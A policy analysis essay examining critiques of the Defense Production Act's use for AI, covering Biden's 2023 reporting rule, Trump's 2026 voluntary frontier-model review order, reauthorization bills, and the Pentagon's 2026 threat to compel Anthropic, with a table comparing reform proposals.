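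Huddleston's warning still has some force, because Trump dropped Biden's use of Section 705 but left the power in place. The bureau had based its proposed rule on the act and an older executive order as well as Biden's, so another administration could try a similar survey without asking Congress. She also warned that people with different policy views might later use the same authority, and the Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic is at least a reminder of how much power the act gives whoever is in office.

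The order was in force too briefly to provide much of a test of the forecasts. Some reporting did occur, because the bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. But the comment period on the permanent rule closed only in October 2024, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final version before Trump took office. Quarterly reporting therefore never had time to slow innovation or lead to licensing.

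The threshold was also too high to affect many models. In September 2024, almost a year after the order was signed, the bureau wrote that 10^26 operations still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Today's leading models have very probably passed it, but the total number that have is uncertain because developers often do not publish how much computing they use. The continued growth of American AI in 2024 therefore does not prove that reporting was harmless, nor does its growth after the revocation prove that the order had been holding it back.

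The bureau proposed to narrow the rule by counting only clusters with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order, but it also added an open-ended category of questions about national security. Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* recommended expanding the quarterly reports and creating a confidential channel for AI company workers. Such pressure from outside groups is what one would expect early in regulatory creep, but there is no way to know whether the bureau would have given in to it.

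### Trump's own order

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not invoke the Defense Production Act. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar operations.

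The administration had considered going further. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. The final order provides for up to 30 days of access, but Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline provided for 90. It also reported that the White House had dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after industry complaints.

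NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) counted those 30 days back from public release. The order's text counts them back from the date a model is released to "other trusted partners", which the government can help choose and which may get the model before the public does. Federal officials could therefore have a model well over a month before ordinary customers.

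The order's wording is weaker than the ban on agency licensing that Defense One also reported. Nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. If Congress created a licensing power, the order would not block it.

Biden's compulsory reporting duties left the models with the companies, whereas a company that joins Trump's optional framework gives officials the model itself. Companies could also tell from the public numerical thresholds in Biden's order whether they were covered, but under Trump's framework they have to ask the government.

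In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, Wayne Crews praised Trump's order for rejecting formal licensing but warned that voluntary cooperation could turn into "an unofficial system of AI governance". Crews was especially wary of officials helping to choose trusted partners, which could give some firms a privileged position. Jessica Melugin, who directs the institute's technology center, thought the order left "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach". Thierer made a similar argument about Biden's order for the R Street Institute in 2023, so free-market analysts have at least applied it to presidents of both parties.

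The 2026 order also gives some reason to doubt the theory that reporting leads to licensing. Officials discussed licensing more than a year after Trump had scrapped Biden's reporting requirements, and the reason they gave was new models' cybersecurity capabilities. Advancing capabilities seem to have created the pressure for licensing, and probably would have done so even without Biden's requirements.

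It is less clear whether companies can comfortably refuse a voluntary request. In a 2026 post promoted by the Cato Institute, Huddleston wrote that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies "what the government is willing to do" to get its way.

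## What the critics want Congress to do

The critics agree that Biden stretched the Defense Production Act, but they disagree about what Congress should do. Some would let the act expire, others would narrow it, and Thierer wants a federal AI law to replace orders like Biden's. Most of them were responding to a reporting rule. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the military's terms, a much stronger use of the act and a harder test of their proposals.

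### Lapse, limits or a narrower purpose

Kimbrell and Czerniawski made the most drastic suggestion. In their 2023 piece for The Hill, they wrote that Congress should "consider allowing the DPA to lapse" in 2025 unless it tightened the act's definitions, gave itself a bigger role and strengthened transparency and oversight. They argued that Congress delegates emergency powers for sudden crises, but that presidents increasingly use them to deal with old policy failures or get around Congress. Their main example was Biden's use of the act during the 2022 baby formula shortage, which they blamed mostly on federal regulation. If AI needs broad oversight, they wrote, Congress should legislate for it.

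The National Taxpayers Union would keep the act, because it thinks presidents need it in a real crisis and that overuse puts those legitimate uses at risk. It asks Congress to:

- define more narrowly when a president may use the act
- require timely congressional approval for new interpretations of it
- let the president keep acting alone in a narrow set of cases directly related to national defense, while newer uses would either expire after a set time or need further action by Congress

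The group's economic argument is that frequent use of the act could discourage investment in the domestic manufacturing it is supposed to support. A company planning an expensive chip factory in the United States has to consider that a president might declare its industry relevant to defense and start directing its output. This is plausible, but the group gives no example of a company that held back investment for this reason.

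Mehra would mostly leave the statute alone and change how presidents use it. Her brief sets three conditions for a lawful order on AI. The order needs a concrete connection to national defense capabilities. It has to address specific, identifiable threats, so general worry about competition with China would not be enough. And its mandates must serve tangible defense needs. She gives three examples of what a president could do:

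- fund autonomous weapons or AI tools for battlefield decisions
- protect the supply chains for chips and other AI hardware used in defense
- require developers "to evaluate and train their AI models" to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks

The last example is surprising from a critic of the 2023 order. Biden asked developers for test results, whereas Mehra would let a president order the tests and some of the training. Section 705 could not easily support such a mandate. Mehra also complains that Biden's disclosure rules would slow American developers, but retraining a model would probably cost a company far more than answering a questionnaire. She defends the burden as serving a military need.

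Mehra is wary of leaving the matter to Congress. Members had introduced more than 120 AI bills, and the few that passed were mainly parts of larger packages that promoted research. She expects that if Congress did regulate AI, members with little technical knowledge would give agencies broad powers. She also warns of regulatory capture, as Thierer and Chilson did when they argued against licensing.

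### A federal law on AI

Thierer has more faith in Congress. In written testimony in March 2024, he asked for a flexible, risk-based national framework that would rely on evolving standards and on negotiation among companies and other interested groups. It would use existing agencies' powers, sector by sector, and preempt (override) state and local AI laws that create a patchwork of conflicting rules. Most importantly for Thierer, it would make permissionless innovation the default.

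He pointed out that the federal government already has 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments, and that many agencies apply product recalls, consumer protection law and civil rights law to algorithms. He wanted regulators to judge what AI systems do, not how developers build them. That principle is an argument against a reporting rule based on how much computing is used in training. It is less useful for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because officials would want to know about the danger before any harm occurred.

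Thierer also advised Congress to break AI policy into pieces, starting with subjects such as data privacy and driverless cars that had support in both parties. He thought one "mega-bill" would fail. This strategy conflicts with his goal of preempting state rules on AI in general, because a law that did so would itself be large and contentious.

### Subsidies and the defense case

In his October 2026 essay, the Cato Institute's Colin Grabow argues more broadly that administrations of both parties have used the act to "subsidize favored industries" while the meaning of national defense kept expanding. His criticism applies mainly to Title III, which provides the money, rather than to the information power Biden used.

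Events that month supported him. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The administration also said DPA funding would increase refining output and lower fuel prices, though experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Title III has limits, but the R Street Institute points out that a president can waive them by deciding that a waiver is necessary to avoid a shortfall. Trump did so in a series of energy decisions in April 2026, and Biden had used the same waiver in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

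Defense analysts tend to see a different problem, in how the act is run. Nadia Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, finds that the Pentagon's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to evaluate many projects. She also thinks it makes less and less sense for the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the act across the government. Her criticisms are reasons to run the act better, not to shrink it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls the act one of the most "pivotal" frameworks for mobilizing the economy and describes its development from a tool of national mobilization into a "steady state mechanism".

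The practical case for permanent powers is that factories and mines take years to build, so a government that waits for a war will get its supplies too late. The Pentagon plans a large role for the act. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion in DPA funding, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The total is more than twice the $13.1 billion that the service counts in appropriations since fiscal 2020.

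Some supporters would extend the act beyond the military. Speaking for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Tucker (2024) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Todd N. Tucker* that the act exists to protect the health of the civilian economy as well. The best evidence for this view is the pandemic, when some members of Congress complained that Trump was too slow to invoke the act. But the case for broad powers mostly supports Titles I and III, so Congress could accept all of it and still stop presidents from using Section 705 to supervise AI developers.

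### Where renewal stands

Kimbrell and Czerniawski got a brief lapse in 2025, but not the reforms they wanted. Most of the act expired on September 30, 2025. In November Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December the annual defense authorization act extended it to September 30, 2026, according to a later Congressional Research Service update. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had introduced that renewal with Tim Scott, a Republican, and praised it in the committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025).

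The latest extension came in a stopgap funding law. The section on the DPA, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), only replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the whole package passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Unless Congress acts again, most of the act will expire on December 11.

The critics emphasize the act's expiry date because it is supposed to make Congress reconsider the law. But Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950. When an extension is a single line in a bill that keeps the government open, few members will vote against it over Section 705.

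The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April. It would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. An amendment to the annual defense bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June contains matching language. In mid-August, the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

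The House bill would give the critics some of what they want. A president could put government orders first under Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would abolish the Title III waiver and require more reports, a public record of DPA actions and testimony to Congress. It would also forbid equity purchases that left the government holding 15 percent or more of a company. In 2025 the Pentagon used the act to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earths miner, a purchase that positioned the Pentagon to become the company's largest shareholder.

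Other parts of the bill do the opposite. It would widen the definition of national defense to include public health emergencies, and it would drop the rule that Congress must pass a law to approve some of the larger Title III projects. Section 705 would remain almost unchanged, except that presidents could not use it to collect sensitive personal information and the maximum fine for refusing a demand would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. A new subcommittee on emerging technology, made up of executive branch officials, would consider how AI affects national defense.

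### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, after months of negotiation over how the military could use the company's models. The Pentagon wanted its AI contractors to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he might label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it, or invoke the DPA to compel it to supply its technology.

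*Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, presented this as a threat of punishment, but noted that Hegseth had apparently not said the military would use Anthropic's AI for either purpose. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth would be telling the Pentagon's suppliers that they could not use Anthropic's models while insisting that the Pentagon must. Ball called this "incoherent", according to The Daily Beast.

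Huddleston, in the Cato Institute's *Expert Available*, objected mainly to the blacklisting. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Andy Kim, objected to the use of the DPA itself. They said it would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Supporters of the act now worried about executive abuse of it, much as the free-market critics had in 2023.

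The legal position was uncertain. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published in Lawfare the day after the meeting, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that it depended on what the government was demanding, and that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways".

The government's legal case depends partly on what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. If it wanted the model Anthropic already sold, without the two limits in the contract, the demand would resemble an ordinary priority order. But Title I is mainly about which orders a company must accept and fill first, and it is less clear that the government may also dictate the conditions of use. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks, the government would have been ordering a product the company did not make, which seems much harder to defend.

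On February 27 Hegseth carried out his threat to blacklist Anthropic by declaring it a supply chain risk, but he did not carry out his threat about the DPA. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations called his statement so broad that it could only be a "power play aimed at destroying the company". Hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more.

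The dispute also shows that Huddleston and Grabow do not object only to Democratic presidents. Mehra had already criticized both Trump's first-term order to keep meatpacking plants open and Biden's order on baby formula, saying that neither shortage threatened national defense.

Other critics were less even-handed. In *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab*, the R Street Institute said Trump could "just as easily" have asked Congress to approve his use of the act for ventilators, a milder criticism than the one of Biden in the title. All the examples of abuse in Kimbrell and Czerniawski's 2023 article came from the Biden administration.

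### The proposals in both cases

Biden demanded information under Section 705, while Hegseth threatened to compel supply, presumably under Title I. Comparing the proposals shows that a reform of one power can leave the other unchanged.

| Proposal | Would it have stopped the 2023 reporting duty? | Would it have stopped the 2026 DPA threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the act lapse | Perhaps not for two years | Yes |
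| Require approval for new uses | Probably | Doubtful |
| Confine the act to defense needs | In part | Probably not |
| Pass a federal AI law | Only if the law said so | Probably not |
| Pass H.R. 7688 | No | Only without a declared emergency |

If Congress had left the act expired after September 2025, Hegseth would have had no Title I to invoke, but he could still have blacklisted Anthropic, as he did. A lapse would have been less effective against the reporting duty, because Section 705 outlasts the act by two years, though a company could have replied that the information no longer helped administer anything. A lapse would also end hundreds of thousands of routine military priority orders a year. Presidents may find substitutes for the act. When it lapsed before the Gulf War, the first President Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order, according to Mehra.

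Awkwardly, the National Taxpayers Union's plan might have blocked Biden's reporting requirement but allowed Hegseth to compel supply to the military. The reporting requirement looks like a new interpretation of the act, so it would probably have needed approval from Congress, although the Commerce Department could have called it an ordinary industry survey. Hegseth could have argued that supplying the military is the kind of direct defense use for which the group would let a president act alone.

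Mehra's conditions have a similar weakness. They would have removed the parts of Biden's rule with little connection to defense, but a version about foreign theft of model weights could have survived. The Pentagon could easily have tied its own use of an AI model to defense capabilities, though it might have had more trouble naming a specific threat that it could not meet under Anthropic's two limits. Mehra even lists autonomous weapons as a proper use, although she proposed funding them, not forcing an unwilling company to help.

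Thierer's framework would have changed little unless Congress wrote limits on Section 705 into it. A court might have held that Biden's order conflicted with such a law, as a court did with Clinton's order in *Reich*. But the Commerce Department is an existing agency using an existing power, as Thierer recommends. A law on commercial AI would also probably not restrict military purchasing.

The House bill would have left Biden's power in place and raised the fine for noncompliance. It would also have made Hegseth's threat depend on a declared emergency. That is a real condition, but a president can usually meet it by declaring an emergency himself. Reforms to the subsidies Grabow criticizes would have affected neither case.

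Of these proposals, only a complete lapse would settle whether the government may use the act to override the conditions a company places on its product. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) asked instead who should set the limits on military AI, and wanted Congress involved. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute whose supporters include corporations. If Congress legislated on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" would have a clearer meaning, and a company would have less reason to write its own limits into a contract.
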